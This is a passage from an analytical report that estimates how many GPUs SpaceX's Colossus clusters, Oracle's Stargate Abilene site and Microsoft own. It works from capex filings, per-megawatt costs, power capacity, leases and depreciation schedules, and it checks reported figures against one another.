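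The two clusters have 430 megawatts of compute power, so at $2.7 million per megawatt they cost $1.16 billion, or about $5,300 per GPU. A single GPU of this generation costs $30,000 or more, so the figure can't include the chips. In Epoch AI's model, construction costs $12 million per megawatt, and the full cost, with servers and networking, is $38 million per megawatt. SpaceX used the construction figure as its benchmark, which also indicates that its own figure excludes the chips.

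The capex figures in the filings also show that the $2.7 million per megawatt doesn't include GPUs. If it did, the $12.7 billion of AI capex in 2025 would have bought 4.7 gigawatts, or 2.4 million GPUs, but SpaceX's installed compute power rose by only about 0.5 gigawatts that year.

PitchBook, a financial data company, nevertheless treated the figure as the full cost. In Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*, it used the $2.7 million and a contract under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to conclude that SpaceX would recover its AI infrastructure capex "in under a month". The next table repeats the calculation with other costs for the same two clusters.

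| Cost used | $ billion | Months of Anthropic's payments |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's construction cost | 1.16 | 0.9 |
| Twice the construction cost | 2.32 | 1.9 |
| SpaceX's construction cost plus servers and networking | 13.6 | 10.9 |
| Epoch AI's estimate, with standard construction costs | 18.6 | 14.9 |

The third row adds $12.4 billion for 110,000 GB200s and 110,000 GB300s at their cluster prices. Leaving out the hardware therefore shortened the payback period by a factor of nearly twelve. (PitchBook gives 2.2 months for twice the cost, which would require about 510 megawatts. At that size the original cost would take 1.1 months to recover, so its two results don't fit together.)

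A second problem is that the contract doesn't match these two clusters. Anthropic rents all of Colossus and part of Colossus II. robonomics estimates that the rented part of Colossus II has 95,000 GPUs, which would bring the total to 325,000. Servers and networking for that many GPUs would have cost about $14.6 billion, or twelve months of payments, not counting construction, electricity or staff.

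A second contract also implies a payback period of months rather than weeks. Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, according to robonomics, or about $8,400 per GPU. If those are GB300s that cost $58,700 each, plus $5,300 per GPU for construction, Google's payments would cover the cost in just under eight months, again not counting running costs.

The $2.7 million is still useful for estimating the hardware share. Servers and networking make up 91% of the $13.6 billion, compared with 68% in Epoch AI's model. SpaceX saved on construction by converting existing industrial buildings. But the draft doesn't define construction costs. Colossus II runs on its own gas-fired power plant, and if the $2.7 million excludes some of that plant's cost, the true share is below 91%.

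### The first half of 2026

SpaceX reported 1.4 gigawatts of installed compute power at the end of June 2026 but did not give a new GPU count. The Decoder added up the clusters in the prospectus, including at least 220,000 GB300s that SpaceX planned to install next, and got about 540,000 GPUs. This total is too low for the two sites because it includes only the first 100,000 of the 230,000 GPUs at Colossus. Including all of them gives about 670,000.

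Even those would draw less than 1.4 gigawatts. If all the GPUs SpaceX added after December were GB300s drawing 2,000 watts each, it had installed about 326,000 of them by June, for a total of 776,000 GPUs. Rounding in the 1.4-gigawatt figure alone could put the total off by 25,000 in either direction.

Satellite images suggest a lower total. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* estimates that Colossus II had at least 830 megawatts of server power on June 15, roughly the original 430 plus the planned 400. Adding 317 megawatts at Colossus gives about 1.15 gigawatts, which is 250 megawatts less than SpaceX reported two weeks later. That is the power of 125,000 GB300s. SpaceX counts GPUs once they are installed, so some may have been waiting for power or cooling. Epoch AI's figure is also a minimum. But the cooling equipment Epoch AI identified supports only about 850 megawatts of IT power, and by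 Epoch AI's usual allowance, 830 megawatts of servers would need about 950. Colossus II therefore probably had too little cooling for the GPUs already there.

The next table compares the estimate from power with estimates from AI capex. It uses the GB300 cluster price of $58,700 for 2026 and the earlier average of $48,200 for 2023 to 2025.

| Basis of estimate | GPUs added, January–June 2026 | GPUs added, 2023–June 2026 |
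|---|---|---|
| Installed compute power | 326,000 | 776,000 |
| All AI capex | 401,000 (+23%) | 792,000 (+2%) |
| 91% of AI capex | 365,000 (+12%) | 720,000 (−7%) |
| 68% of AI capex | 273,000 (−16%) | 538,000 (−31%) |

Even counting all AI capex gives too few GPUs for 2023 to 2025. It gives too many for early 2026, probably because SpaceX was paying for equipment that had arrived the year before. These timing errors largely cancel over the whole period, and the 91% share gives a GPU count within 7% of the estimate from power. The standard 68% share still gives a count nearly a third too low, because it deducts far more for buildings than SpaceX seems to have spent.

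The cancellation may be less complete than it looks, because SpaceX could have owed its suppliers even more in June than in December, and higher memory prices may have pushed the cost of a GB300 cluster above $58,700.

Later balance-sheet figures support a high hardware share. Secondary reports list SpaceX's assets as including $23.85 billion of servers and networking, $2.97 billion of data center infrastructure and $14.05 billion of construction in progress. The servers and networking figure is 5% above the December 2025 amount in the filing, so these are probably the March 2026 balances. Excluding construction in progress, servers and networking make up 89% of the total, close to the 91% calculated from the construction cost.

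If the date is right, the servers and networking line, which worked best in December, was already misleading by March. It rose by only $1.2 billion in the quarter, enough for about 20,000 GB300s, while the increase in compute power implies about 126,000. SpaceX had probably installed the rest but not yet recorded them as in service, so their cost would still be under construction in progress. That cost would be about $6.2 billion, or 44% of construction in progress, and the remainder would be for buildings, power equipment, rockets and satellites.

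## Stargate Abilene: $40 billion reported for 400,000 chips

OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion building program by OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. No company publishes separate accounts for the site. The best-known figure for its chip spending is from a May 2025 Financial Times report that Oracle would spend around $40 billion on Nvidia chips for Abilene, according to Reuters' *Oracle to buy $40 billion of Nvidia chips* (2025). DBTA's *Oracle Makes $40B Deal with NVIDIA for AI Data Center in Texas* puts the purchase at about 400,000 GB200s.

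Spending $40 billion on 400,000 GPUs works out to $100,000 per GPU, nearly twice the GB200 cluster price of $54,100. At the cluster price, 400,000 GPUs would cost $21.6 billion. Epoch AI, which uses a slightly lower price, puts the cost at about $20 billion and considers the two reported numbers inconsistent. Dividing the $40 billion by the cluster price would give an estimate of 739,000 GPUs, 85% more than the reported count.

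### Who pays for what

Crusoe, an AI infrastructure company, builds and operates the data center. It shares the cost with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital and the data center investor Primary Digital Infrastructure. In October 2024 the three formed a $3.4 billion joint venture for the first two buildings, with 206 megawatts of capacity (Crusoe, 2024). By May 2025 the venture had grown to $15 billion, for eight buildings and 1.2 gigawatts (Crusoe, 2025).

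Sacra breaks the financing down into $9.6 billion of debt from JPMorgan and $5 billion of equity from Crusoe and Blue Owl. These add up to $14.6 billion, close to the $15 billion. Sacra also mentions a $7.1 billion construction loan for the last six buildings, again led by JPMorgan. That loan is probably part of the $9.6 billion, because counting it separately would bring the total to $21.7 billion, well above the $15 billion.

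Oracle has agreed to lease the site for 15 years. It buys and installs the computing equipment and rents the computing power to OpenAI. Stargate itself has no financial role at Abilene, according to The Decoder's *Oracle drops $40 billion on Nvidia chips for OpenAI's Texas mega-facility*.

| Who pays | For what | Amount | Whose capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crusoe and its partners | Buildings, power, cooling | $15 billion | The joint venture's |
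| Oracle | Servers and networking | $40 billion reported, $21.6 billion at the cluster price | Oracle's |
| OpenAI | Use of the computers | Not public | None, because rent is a running cost |

The $15 billion for the buildings is $18 million per megawatt of IT power, 50% more than the $12 million in Epoch AI's cost model. The site has its own gas-fired power plant, which the model doesn't allow for, and the $15 billion may include interest and fees. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the whole site's capital cost at $31.2 billion, but this comes from the standard rate and includes only $9.9 billion for construction. With $15 billion instead, the total rises to $36.4 billion and the hardware share falls from 68% to 59%.

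### Possible explanations for the extra $18 billion

The reported $40 billion could include the buildings, or chips for a later expansion of the site. Alternatively, "GB200" could mean Nvidia's module with two GPUs and a CPU, which would double the number of GPUs. For each reading, the table shows the cost at the usual prices and the IT power the GPUs would need.

| What the $40 billion covers | GPUs | Expected cost | IT power needed |
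|---|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment for 400,000 GPUs | 400,000 | $21.6 billion | 832 MW |
| The same, plus the buildings | 400,000 | $36.6 billion | 832 MW |
| Computing equipment, including an expansion | 703,000 | $38.0 billion | 1,460 MW |
| Computing equipment for 400,000 two-GPU modules | 800,000 | $43.3 billion | 1,660 MW |

All three explanations bring the cost within 10% of $40 billion, so the price can't determine which is right.

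The explanation that the $40 billion includes the buildings conflicts with the rest of the coverage, which described the figure as Oracle's spending on chips and gave the $15 billion for the site separately, as money raised by its owners. For the explanation to be right, someone must have quoted the cost of the whole project as Oracle's chip bill. That mistake is common enough, and Epoch AI lists it as a possibility.

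OpenAI planned to expand Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts of total power, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). With the same overheads as the existing buildings, the extra 900 megawatts would have supported about 303,000 more GB200s. A fact sheet from Oracle (2025) mentions a "nearby expansion" of Abilene. It dates from September, four months after the Financial Times report, but the companies could already have been discussing the expansion in May. However, 400,000 GPUs is the capacity of the original eight buildings, so if the $40 billion included the expansion, it would cover a larger project than the chip count does.

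SiliconANGLE's *Oracle reported to buy 400,000 Nvidia chips for first Stargate data center* (2025) interpreted the order as being for two-GPU modules, which would make the price a normal $50,000 per GPU. Techzine's *Oracle invests $40 billion in Nvidia GB200 superchips for OpenAI* interpreted it the same way, but questioned whether the site would have enough power.

### Checking the chip count against the power

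The site doesn't have enough power for 800,000 GPUs. Each building has 103 megawatts of IT power, so the eight buildings have 824 megawatts. At 2,080 watts each, 400,000 GPUs need 832 megawatts, about 1% more than the site has, and 800,000 would need 1,660 megawatts.

Total power gives the same answer. Epoch AI compared six estimates of the power each Abilene building draws, based on evidence such as substations, gas turbines and cooling equipment. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Eight buildings would then draw 1,176 megawatts, which agrees with the announced 1.2 gigawatts. With cooling, 800,000 GPUs would need about 2.4 gigawatts. Even at the highest estimate, the site would draw only 1,520 megawatts, which is too little for 800,000 GPUs and their servers before counting cooling.

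Deliveries confirm that Oracle counts single GPUs. According to Converge Digest, Oracle had delivered more than 96,000 GB200s to Abilene by December 2025, when two buildings with 206 megawatts of capacity were ready or nearly ready. If Oracle were counting two-GPU modules, the 192,000 GPUs would have needed about 400 megawatts.

Power therefore rules out the two-GPU explanation but can't distinguish between the other two. Someone may also have calculated the $40 billion from the chip count, pricing 400,000 modules when the order was for 400,000 GPUs. No public document shows how the newspaper's sources arrived at the figure.

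Other announcements about Abilene need the same check:

- Crusoe wrote in May 2025 that each building would operate up to 50,000 "GB200 NVL72s". Taken literally, 50,000 of these 72-GPU racks would hold 3.6 million GPUs and need 7.5 gigawatts. Crusoe meant 50,000 GPUs, as its earlier figure of 100,000 GPUs for two buildings shows. Epoch AI finds that people in the industry often use the name in this way.
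- A Crusoe press release on Business Wire from July 2024 gave up to 100,000 GPUs for each building. With 103 megawatts per building, that leaves 1,030 watts per GPU, less than the 1,200 watts that a B200 in a GB200 rack can draw on its own.
- Oracle advertises clusters of up to 800,000 Nvidia GPUs, using a network design that it first installed at Abilene. This is the initial maximum size of a product for sites of several gigawatts, and the match with twice 400,000 is a coincidence.

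Confusing IT power with total power causes errors here too. In a check on its CoreWeave estimate, Epoch AI lists Abilene's IT power in March 2026 as 590 megawatts. That is almost exactly the total power of four buildings, whose IT power is 412 megawatts. Dividing 590 megawatts by 2,080 watts per GPU would give 284,000 GPUs, but the buildings were designed to hold 200,000.

### What Oracle had installed by late 2026

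The next table combines Oracle's statements with Epoch AI's estimates from satellite images and permits. The GPU counts assume 50,000 per building, except the December 2025 count, which comes from Oracle.

| Date | Evidence | IT power | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Building 1 in operation (estimate) | 103 MW | 50,000 |
| December 2025 | Oracle's delivery count, two buildings | 206 MW | Over 96,000 |
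| June 2026 | Oracle: 42% of capacity delivered | 346 MW | 168,000 |
| September 2026 | Oracle: six of eight buildings delivered | 618 MW | 300,000 |
| November 2026 | All eight buildings in operation (estimate) | 824 MW | 400,000 |

The 42% figure comes from The Next Web. The September figures come from Oracle's earnings call, which Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* quotes at length. On that call, Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, also said that Oracle had delivered 131,000 GPUs to Abilene from June to August, 1.9 times as many as in the previous quarter.

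These figures give an estimate of the full site that doesn't depend on Crusoe's 50,000 GPUs per building. Between June and September, the delivered share of the site's capacity rose from 42% to 75%, or by 33 percentage points. If 131,000 GPUs fill 33% of the site, the whole site holds 397,000. Rounding in the 42% could move that total by about 6,000 in either direction. The 272 megawatts added over the summer works out to 2,076 watts of IT power per GPU, almost exactly the standard allowance for a GB200. A GB300 needs about 2,260 watts, so the same power would have supported only 120,000 of those. Epoch AI believes the site has both types, but most of the summer's deliveries were probably GB200s.

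The last 100,000 GPUs are less certain. At the end of July, buildings 5 to 8 had roofs but still needed interior work, and in September Oracle gave no date for the final two buildings. Epoch AI estimates that they opened around November 1. It bases this on building 3, which looked about the same in September 2025 as building 8 did in March 2026, and which took another seven months.

This way of dating buildings has already proved too optimistic at Abilene. In mid-April, Epoch AI estimated that four buildings were operating. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational, enough for only two buildings, and Epoch AI moved the opening of buildings 3 and 4 to late May. Even that may be slightly early, since 42% of the site is about three and a half buildings. The firm count for late 2026 is therefore 300,000 GPUs, and 400,000 is likely if the last two buildings opened on schedule.

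The Financial Times report gave the right number of chips but too early a date. The newspaper expected the site to be fully operational by mid-2026, but Oracle had delivered less than half of it by then. Lockwood cites an earlier plan for 64,000 GPUs at Abilene by 2026, a number Oracle had exceeded by December 2025.

### Oracle's capex

Oracle's capex includes the chips at Abilene but not the buildings. In December 2025, its principal financial officer, Doug Kehring, told investors that most of the company's capex goes to data center equipment, while leases cover the land, buildings and power. He added that Oracle starts paying for a lease only when the developer delivers the completed data center and its utilities (quoted in Ford and King, 2025, *Oracle slides by most since January on mounting AI spending*). Oracle will therefore record the $15 billion for Abilene's construction as lease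 obligations and rent over 15 years.

The hardware share of Oracle's capex should therefore be close to 100%, as at CoreWeave, and using the standard 68% would make the chip count about a third too low. But not all of Oracle's equipment is for AI, because the company still runs large database and business software services.

The site share is much harder to choose. Epoch AI calculated that about half of the Nvidia computing capacity Oracle bought in the first nine months of 2025 went to Abilene, assuming the site had 100,000 GPUs by September. Its later page on the site shows only the first building operating then, which would lower the share to about a quarter. In the summer of 2026, Oracle delivered more than 300,000 GPUs to customers across all its sites, according to Oracle (2026), so the 131,000 at Abilene were at most 44% of the total.

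Even with a known share, the calculation gives a poor estimate for that quarter. Oracle's capex from June to August was $28.45 billion. Dividing 44% of that by the cluster price gives about 230,000 GPUs for Abilene, 75% more than the 131,000 Oracle delivered. For the whole company, the quarter's capex works out to almost $95,000 per GPU delivered, close to the figure that looked strange in the Financial Times report.

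Timing probably explains part of the gap. Oracle still had two buildings to fill at Abilene and planned to hand over its first Vera Rubin systems the following quarter, so it would have bought some of that equipment by August. Measuring over a longer period narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Oracle's capex was about $84 billion from June 2025, when the first racks reached Abilene, to August 2026. Its statements imply that it delivered about 2,000 megawatts in those 15 months, which works out to $42 million per megawatt, compared with $26 million for servers and networking in Epoch AI's model. Ordinary cloud equipment, higher component prices and hardware bought before its building was ready could all contribute to the difference, but Oracle doesn't publish the amounts.

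### When customers pay for the chips

Oracle also reports a net capex figure of $17.97 billion, which is the $28.45 billion minus about $10.5 billion that customers had prepaid. The net figure helps investors see how much Oracle must borrow, but it is the wrong one for counting chips because it leaves out GPUs that customers prepaid for. Applied to Abilene in the same way as before, it gives 145,000 GPUs, which is only 11% too many. The result is close by accident, because leaving out the customers' money offsets Oracle's spending on other equipment and later deliveries.

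The choice between net and reported capex matters more for the fiscal year to May 2027. The Next Web reports that Oracle plans about $70 billion of net capex that year, and that the reported figure will be $20 to $25 billion higher. An analyst who mistook the net figure for the full one would miss 22% to 26% of the spending.

Some Oracle customers supply the GPUs themselves, so an Oracle data center can hold chips that don't appear in Oracle's capex. In June 2026, Oracle (2026) put the prepaid and customer-supplied hardware in its large AI contracts at $75 billion but did not give separate figures for the two. This probably makes little difference at Abilene, since Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner of the chips.

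### Announced, committed and spent money

The $40 billion was a leaked figure for what Oracle intended to buy. By April 2026, Epoch AI judged that Oracle could not yet have spent that much on one site, because its capex for the whole company was only about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025. Oracle has since spent enough in total to make $40 billion at Abilene possible, but at the cluster price, the 300,000 GPUs it had delivered there by September cost only about $16 billion.

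Committed money is a legal obligation, but not necessarily one to buy chips. Oracle's 15-year lease commits it to pay for buildings, and only once they are ready. A signed order for GPUs is a better guide to future chips, although the supplier may deliver late and the buyer may send the chips to another site. Capex includes only money already spent, and Oracle's includes equipment its customers can't yet use.

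Planned spending can rise or fall before the money is spent. In September 2025 Oracle forecast capex of about $35 billion for the fiscal year to May 2026. It raised that forecast to $50 billion in December and spent $55.7 billion. At Abilene, however, OpenAI dropped the expansion and decided to put the capacity at other sites, and Microsoft took the adjacent 900 megawatts, as Epoch AI reported in April 2026. If the $40 billion included the expansion, about $16 billion of it was for chips that Oracle will not install there. An analyst who kept the old plan in Oracle's total and added Microsoft's new one would count the same 900 megawatts twice.

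## Microsoft: spending by asset class, and depreciation

Microsoft doesn't publish how many accelerators it owns, so there is no actual count to check an estimate against. It reports the original cost of its property and equipment by class. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft and Meta are the only ones of the largest cloud companies that do this every quarter rather than once a year. The table shows amounts in millions of dollars from Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026.

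| Class, at original cost | June 2025 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers, network equipment, and software | 132,836 | 215,874 | +83,038 |
| Buildings and improvements | 137,921 | 182,749 | +44,828 |
| Leasehold improvements | 12,117 | 16,348 | +4,231 |
| Land | 9,338 | 10,546 | +1,208 |
| Furniture and equipment | 6,407 | 6,250 | −157 |
| Gross property and equipment | 298,619 | 431,767 | +133,148 |

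The GPUs are in the top row, which accounts for 62% of the year's growth. The totals include assets under finance leases, which are mainly data center sites. Microsoft doesn't list construction in progress separately, so the figures also include unfinished buildings and probably servers not yet installed.

### From equipment growth to a GPU count

Epoch AI found that Microsoft's gross property and equipment grew by $68 billion in the second half of 2025, with computing equipment making up 57% of the growth and buildings 39%. The total matches the balance sheet in Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q2*, which implies a gross figure of $366.1 billion in December, $67.5 billion more than in June.

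The equipment part is $38.8 billion. Dividing it by Epoch AI's B200 cluster price per GPU, $54,080 before rounding, gives about 717,000 GPUs. That estimate would be right only if all the growth in equipment came from new B200 clusters.

The largest correction, which lowers the estimate, is for ordinary servers. Microsoft's email, office software, databases and games run mostly on machines without accelerators, and the asset class also includes their storage and switches. The estimate falls to 537,000 GPUs if ordinary equipment made up a quarter of the growth, and to 358,000 if it made up half. Microsoft doesn't publish the split, so an analyst would have to look for it elsewhere, for example in Nvidia's sales.

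Software also lowers the estimate, but probably not by much. The class includes only software for Microsoft's own use, and Epoch AI notes that executives haven't mentioned it on earnings calls as a reason for the growth in capex.

The count could be higher or lower depending on the type of GPU. At the B300 cluster price of $58,700 per GPU, the same spending buys 660,000 GPUs. H100s and H200s cost less, so the count would be higher if Microsoft bought some of those.

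### Equipment that Microsoft retired

Gross assets grow each year by additions minus retirements. The $38.8 billion is net of the old equipment Microsoft removed from its books, so accounting for retirements raises the estimate.

Suppose a company buys $300 million of servers and $200 million of buildings in a year, and scraps $100 million of old servers. Servers made up 60% of its purchases, but only 50% of the growth in its gross assets ($200 million of $400 million). Companies replace servers much more often than buildings, so growth in gross assets nearly always understates equipment's share of spending.

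Microsoft doesn't report its retirements, but an analyst can estimate them by subtracting the growth in gross assets from the additions. In the second half of 2025, Microsoft paid $49.3 billion in cash for property and equipment. It also took on $15.5 billion of assets under new finance leases, and its unpaid bills for property and equipment rose by about $16 billion. These additions come to about $81 billion, which is $13 billion more than the growth in gross assets. If all $13 billion of these estimated retirements were computing equipment, Microsoft bought $51.8 billion of new computing equipment. That would be 64% of its additions and enough for 957,000 GPUs.

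Accumulated depreciation implies a much smaller figure. When a company scraps a fully depreciated server, it deducts the server's cost from both gross assets and accumulated depreciation. Microsoft charged about $15.0 billion of depreciation in those six months, but accumulated depreciation rose by $11.3 billion, so disposals removed only about $3.7 billion from it. Either Microsoft disposed of a lot of equipment long before the end of its useful life, or the three kinds of additions overlap in some way not explained in the filings.

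The accounts for April to June 2026 support the smaller figure. Microsoft's own capex total for the quarter was $41.0 billion, and gross assets grew by $36.8 billion, which implies retirements of $4.2 billion. Accumulated depreciation implies retirements of $3.3 billion. Adding up cash payments, new finance leases and the rise in unpaid bills would give about $8 billion.

Including $3.7 billion of retirements, equipment was 59% of what Microsoft added in the second half of 2025, which raises the estimated chip count from 717,000 to 785,000. This share is consistent with Microsoft's comments to investors. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported that short-lived assets, mainly CPUs and GPUs, were roughly half of Microsoft's capex from July to September 2025, and 财联社 reported about 66% for the next three quarters. The average for the last two quarters of 2025 is 58%.

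Not all of the extra equipment would be GPUs. Most of the servers Microsoft retired dated from before the AI boom, and it probably replaced many of them with ordinary servers.

### Unpaid bills and server parts

The $16 billion rise in unpaid bills affects when the hardware appears in an estimate. Microsoft received the equipment in 2025, so it is included in the $68 billion growth in gross assets, but the company paid for most of it in 2026. Epoch AI's standard capex measure, which adds cash payments and new finance leases, therefore doesn't include it in 2025. Gross assets grew by about $3 billion more than that measure. If Microsoft had paid the bills in 2025, the measure would have been about $13 billion higher than the growth in gross assets.

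If all $16 billion was for B200 clusters, it would cover 296,000 GPUs. An analyst who relied on cash payments would assign those GPUs to the wrong year. The error recurs only if the unpaid balance keeps growing. That balance was $22.6 billion in March 2026, about the same as in December, so cash payments from January to March roughly matched deliveries. By June it had risen again, to $26.7 billion.

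A GPU that Microsoft has received may also not be running yet. In October 2025 Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said that the company had been short of space and power in recent years, not GPUs and CPUs, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. BTW Media reports that the time between a GPU's arrival and its first use fell by nearly half in Microsoft's largest regions during the year to June 2026.

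Some hardware spending doesn't appear in capex at first. In June 2026, other companies owed Microsoft $27.8 billion related to "activities to facilitate the purchase of server components", up from $8.2 billion a year earlier, according to its annual report. Microsoft probably buys scarce parts, such as memory, and passes them to the manufacturers that build its servers. If so, the parts enter capex when Microsoft buys the finished servers, and adding the $27.8 billion to capex would count them twice. The increase still suggests that more servers are on the way.

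### Net book value and useful life

The calculations above use original cost. Many summaries of company accounts give only net property and equipment, which depends on how quickly a company depreciates its assets.

In a hypothetical case, three companies each buy 1,000 servers for $600,000 apiece and use that price to estimate a server count three years later. They differ only in the useful life they chose for the servers.

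| Useful life | Yearly depreciation | Gross cost after three years | Net value after three years | Servers estimated from gross | Servers estimated from net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | $150 million | $600 million | $150 million | 1,000 | 250 |
| Five years | $120 million | $600 million | $240 million | 1,000 | 400 |
| Six years | $100 million | $600 million | $300 million | 1,000 | 500 |

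All three companies still run 1,000 servers each. The estimate from net value is too low for each company, and it makes the third company's fleet look twice as large as the first's. After five years, the first two companies would seem to have no servers. Gross cost gives the right answer until the companies start to retire machines.

Outsiders can't calculate the net value of Microsoft's servers, because the company gives one accumulated depreciation figure for all its assets. Net property and equipment was $313.1 billion in June 2026, 27% less than the gross figure. The percentage gap must be wider for servers alone, because they are depreciated much faster than buildings, and land isn't depreciated at all.

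Working back from the yearly depreciation charge, which gave good results for CoreWeave, is also less reliable for Microsoft. Microsoft's depreciation from April to June 2026 was about $10.3 billion. Multiplying that by four quarters and six years gives $247 billion. The server class averaged $203 billion over the quarter, so the estimate is 22% too high, because it treats depreciation on buildings as if it were for servers.

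If each asset class is depreciated over its own life (six years for servers, 15 for buildings and leasehold improvements, and five for furniture), the quarter's charge should have been about $12.0 billion, $1.7 billion more than it was. Some assets were therefore not depreciating, either because they were not yet in service or because Microsoft had already written them down to zero. The shortfall corresponds to about $40 billion of servers, $100 billion of buildings, or a mix of the two. Unfinished buildings are likely to account for a large part of it, but the accounts don't show how much.

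### Four, five or six years for AI servers

Microsoft depreciated its servers over four years until July 2022, when it switched to six. Its latest annual report gives a range of two to six years for servers and network equipment. Google uses six years and Meta five and a half. Amazon shortened the depreciation period for some of its servers from six years to five at the start of 2025, citing the pace of development in AI.

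Critics think even five years is too long. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, argued in November 2025 that new generations of AI chips arrive every two to three years. He estimated that the large cloud companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

The argument doesn't depend on the chips breaking down, because in a data center that is short of power, an old GPU takes up electricity that a newer one would use more efficiently. By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 needs 1,472 watts of IT power, while a B200 needs about 820 watts for each H100-equivalent. Replacing H100s with B200s would give the owner 79% more computing capacity from the same power supply, so the owner might do this long before the H100s stopped working.

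Defenders of a six-year useful life point to old GPUs that are still in heavy use. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said in November 2025 that A100s from about six years earlier were still running at full utilization. Owners can move older chips from training the largest models to less demanding work, such as running smaller ones. Kress and Burry both had money at stake, since Nvidia sells the GPUs and Burry had bet against its shares.

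The case for six years is strongest while computing power is scarce. Hood said in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). During a shortage, an old GPU can be worth running even if a new one would earn more. If the shortage ended, customers could choose the newer chips, and owners might retire old ones early. Microsoft says it reduces this risk by matching its purchases of short-lived assets to the length of customer contracts.

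Microsoft's accounts can't yet settle the dispute because most of its AI servers are less than four years old. At least $83 billion of its $216 billion of computing equipment was less than a year old in June 2026. Microsoft also adopted the six-year life before the AI boom, when its experience was mainly with ordinary servers.

Depreciating $216 billion of equipment over six years costs $36 billion a year. Depreciating it over four years would cost $54 billion a year, and the extra $18 billion equals 12% of Microsoft's operating income for the year to June 2026.

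Service life matters much less for the number of chips in use, because most of them are new. To estimate that number, an analyst adds up purchases over the years that chips actually stay in service. If purchases grew by 72% a year, the recent growth rate of capex at the five largest spenders, counting the last four years instead of six would reduce the total by 8%, and counting five would reduce it by 3%. If purchases had been flat, the reductions would be 33% and 17%, so the number of years counted will matter more once growth slows. These percentages are for dollars spent. The effect on the number of chips is somewhat larger because older chips were cheaper.

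### Longer lives for buildings

In July 2026 Microsoft extended the useful life of its data centers and offices from 15 years to 25, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*. A company applies such a change to the value still on its books. For example, a five-year-old building that cost $150 million has $100 million left to depreciate. The change spreads that amount over twenty more years instead of ten, so the yearly charge falls from $10 million to $5 million.

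CFO Dive reported that Hood expected only a small benefit to operating income in the first year and a greater effect on capex. US companies normally classify a lease as a finance lease if it covers most of the asset's remaining life, and many set the threshold at 75%. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year building life but only 60% of a 25-year one. The lease on the 25-year building is therefore an operating lease, which Microsoft leaves out of its capex, unless it meets another test for a finance lease, such as rent worth nearly the full value of the building.

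The company lowered its capex forecast for 2026 from about $190 billion to $175 billion only because the accounting treatment of some buildings had changed, and it said its investment plans were the same. An analyst who applied the standard 68% hardware share to both forecasts would wrongly conclude that Microsoft had canceled 174,000 B300s. Hood's October forecast was lower again, at about $170 billion.

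Most of these buildings are not in the accounts yet. At the end of June 2026, Microsoft had signed $329.1 billion of leases that had not begun, mainly for data centers, up from $196.6 billion three months earlier. The leases start between mid-2026 and mid-2033 and run for one to 20 years, and some still depend on contractual conditions. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) puts the total of such leases for Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle at about $1.3 trillion.

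As with CoreWeave's leases, the $329.1 billion is future rent, not a budget for chips. It also doesn't measure one year's new contracts, because, as BTW Media points out, the balance also changes when leases begin, when the parties revise them or when a condition fails.

As these leases begin, many of the buildings will stay out of both capex and gross property and equipment, but both will include the GPUs Microsoft buys for those buildings. Microsoft's accounts will become more like those of Oracle and CoreWeave, which mostly rent their buildings. An analyst who keeps using 68% will then undercount the chips.

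### July to September 2026

The table splits Microsoft's capex for the latest two quarters into short-lived and long-lived assets, using a short-lived share of 75% for July to September and two thirds for April to June.

| $ billion | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total capex | 41.0 | 45.2 |
| Short-lived assets | 27.3 | 33.9 |
| Long-lived assets | 13.7 | 11.3 |

The accounting change may explain much of the rise in the short-lived share, which 财联社 took as a sign that Microsoft was giving priority to equipment that quickly earns revenue. Finance leases, mainly for large data center sites, were $5.6 billion of the long-lived spending from April to June. Without them, the short-lived share for that quarter would already have been 77%. Hood also attributed the lower-than-expected capex to late deliveries of capacity from other companies. But the treatment of building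 leases can't explain the 24% rise in spending on short-lived assets over three months.

Higher prices explain part of it. Microsoft's original $190 billion forecast included about $25 billion for higher component prices, according to *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue* (Huamani, 2026). If two thirds of the forecast was for short-lived assets and the entire price increase fell on them, those assets would cost about 25% more than at the old prices.

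At the B300 cluster price, $33.9 billion buys 578,000 GPUs, or 464,000 with the price increase. The lower figure still has to be reduced to account for ordinary servers and CPUs, and any Vera Rubin systems would reduce it further because they cost more per GPU.

Power offers a rough check for the previous quarter. Microsoft said it added about a gigawatt of capacity from April to June, while its server class grew by $25.0 billion. That sum would buy 426,000 B300s, and a gigawatt of IT power would run 443,000. The two counts are close, but Microsoft didn't say whether the gigawatt was IT power. If it was total power, it would run only 316,000 to 369,000. Some of the new capacity may also be for ordinary servers or for machines that had not arrived.

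Microsoft also uses GPUs that it doesn't own. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) describes Microsoft's reliance on specialist AI clouds, a reliance the company is now reviewing. A count of the hardware Microsoft has bought may leave out much of this rented capacity.

### From the company to Fairwater

Fairwater is a data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, that Microsoft has called the most powerful in the world for AI. In October 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that it would go online in 2026 and grow to two gigawatts. Estimating its number of GPUs would require knowing what share of Microsoft's capital spending went to Fairwater, but Microsoft doesn't publish spending by site.

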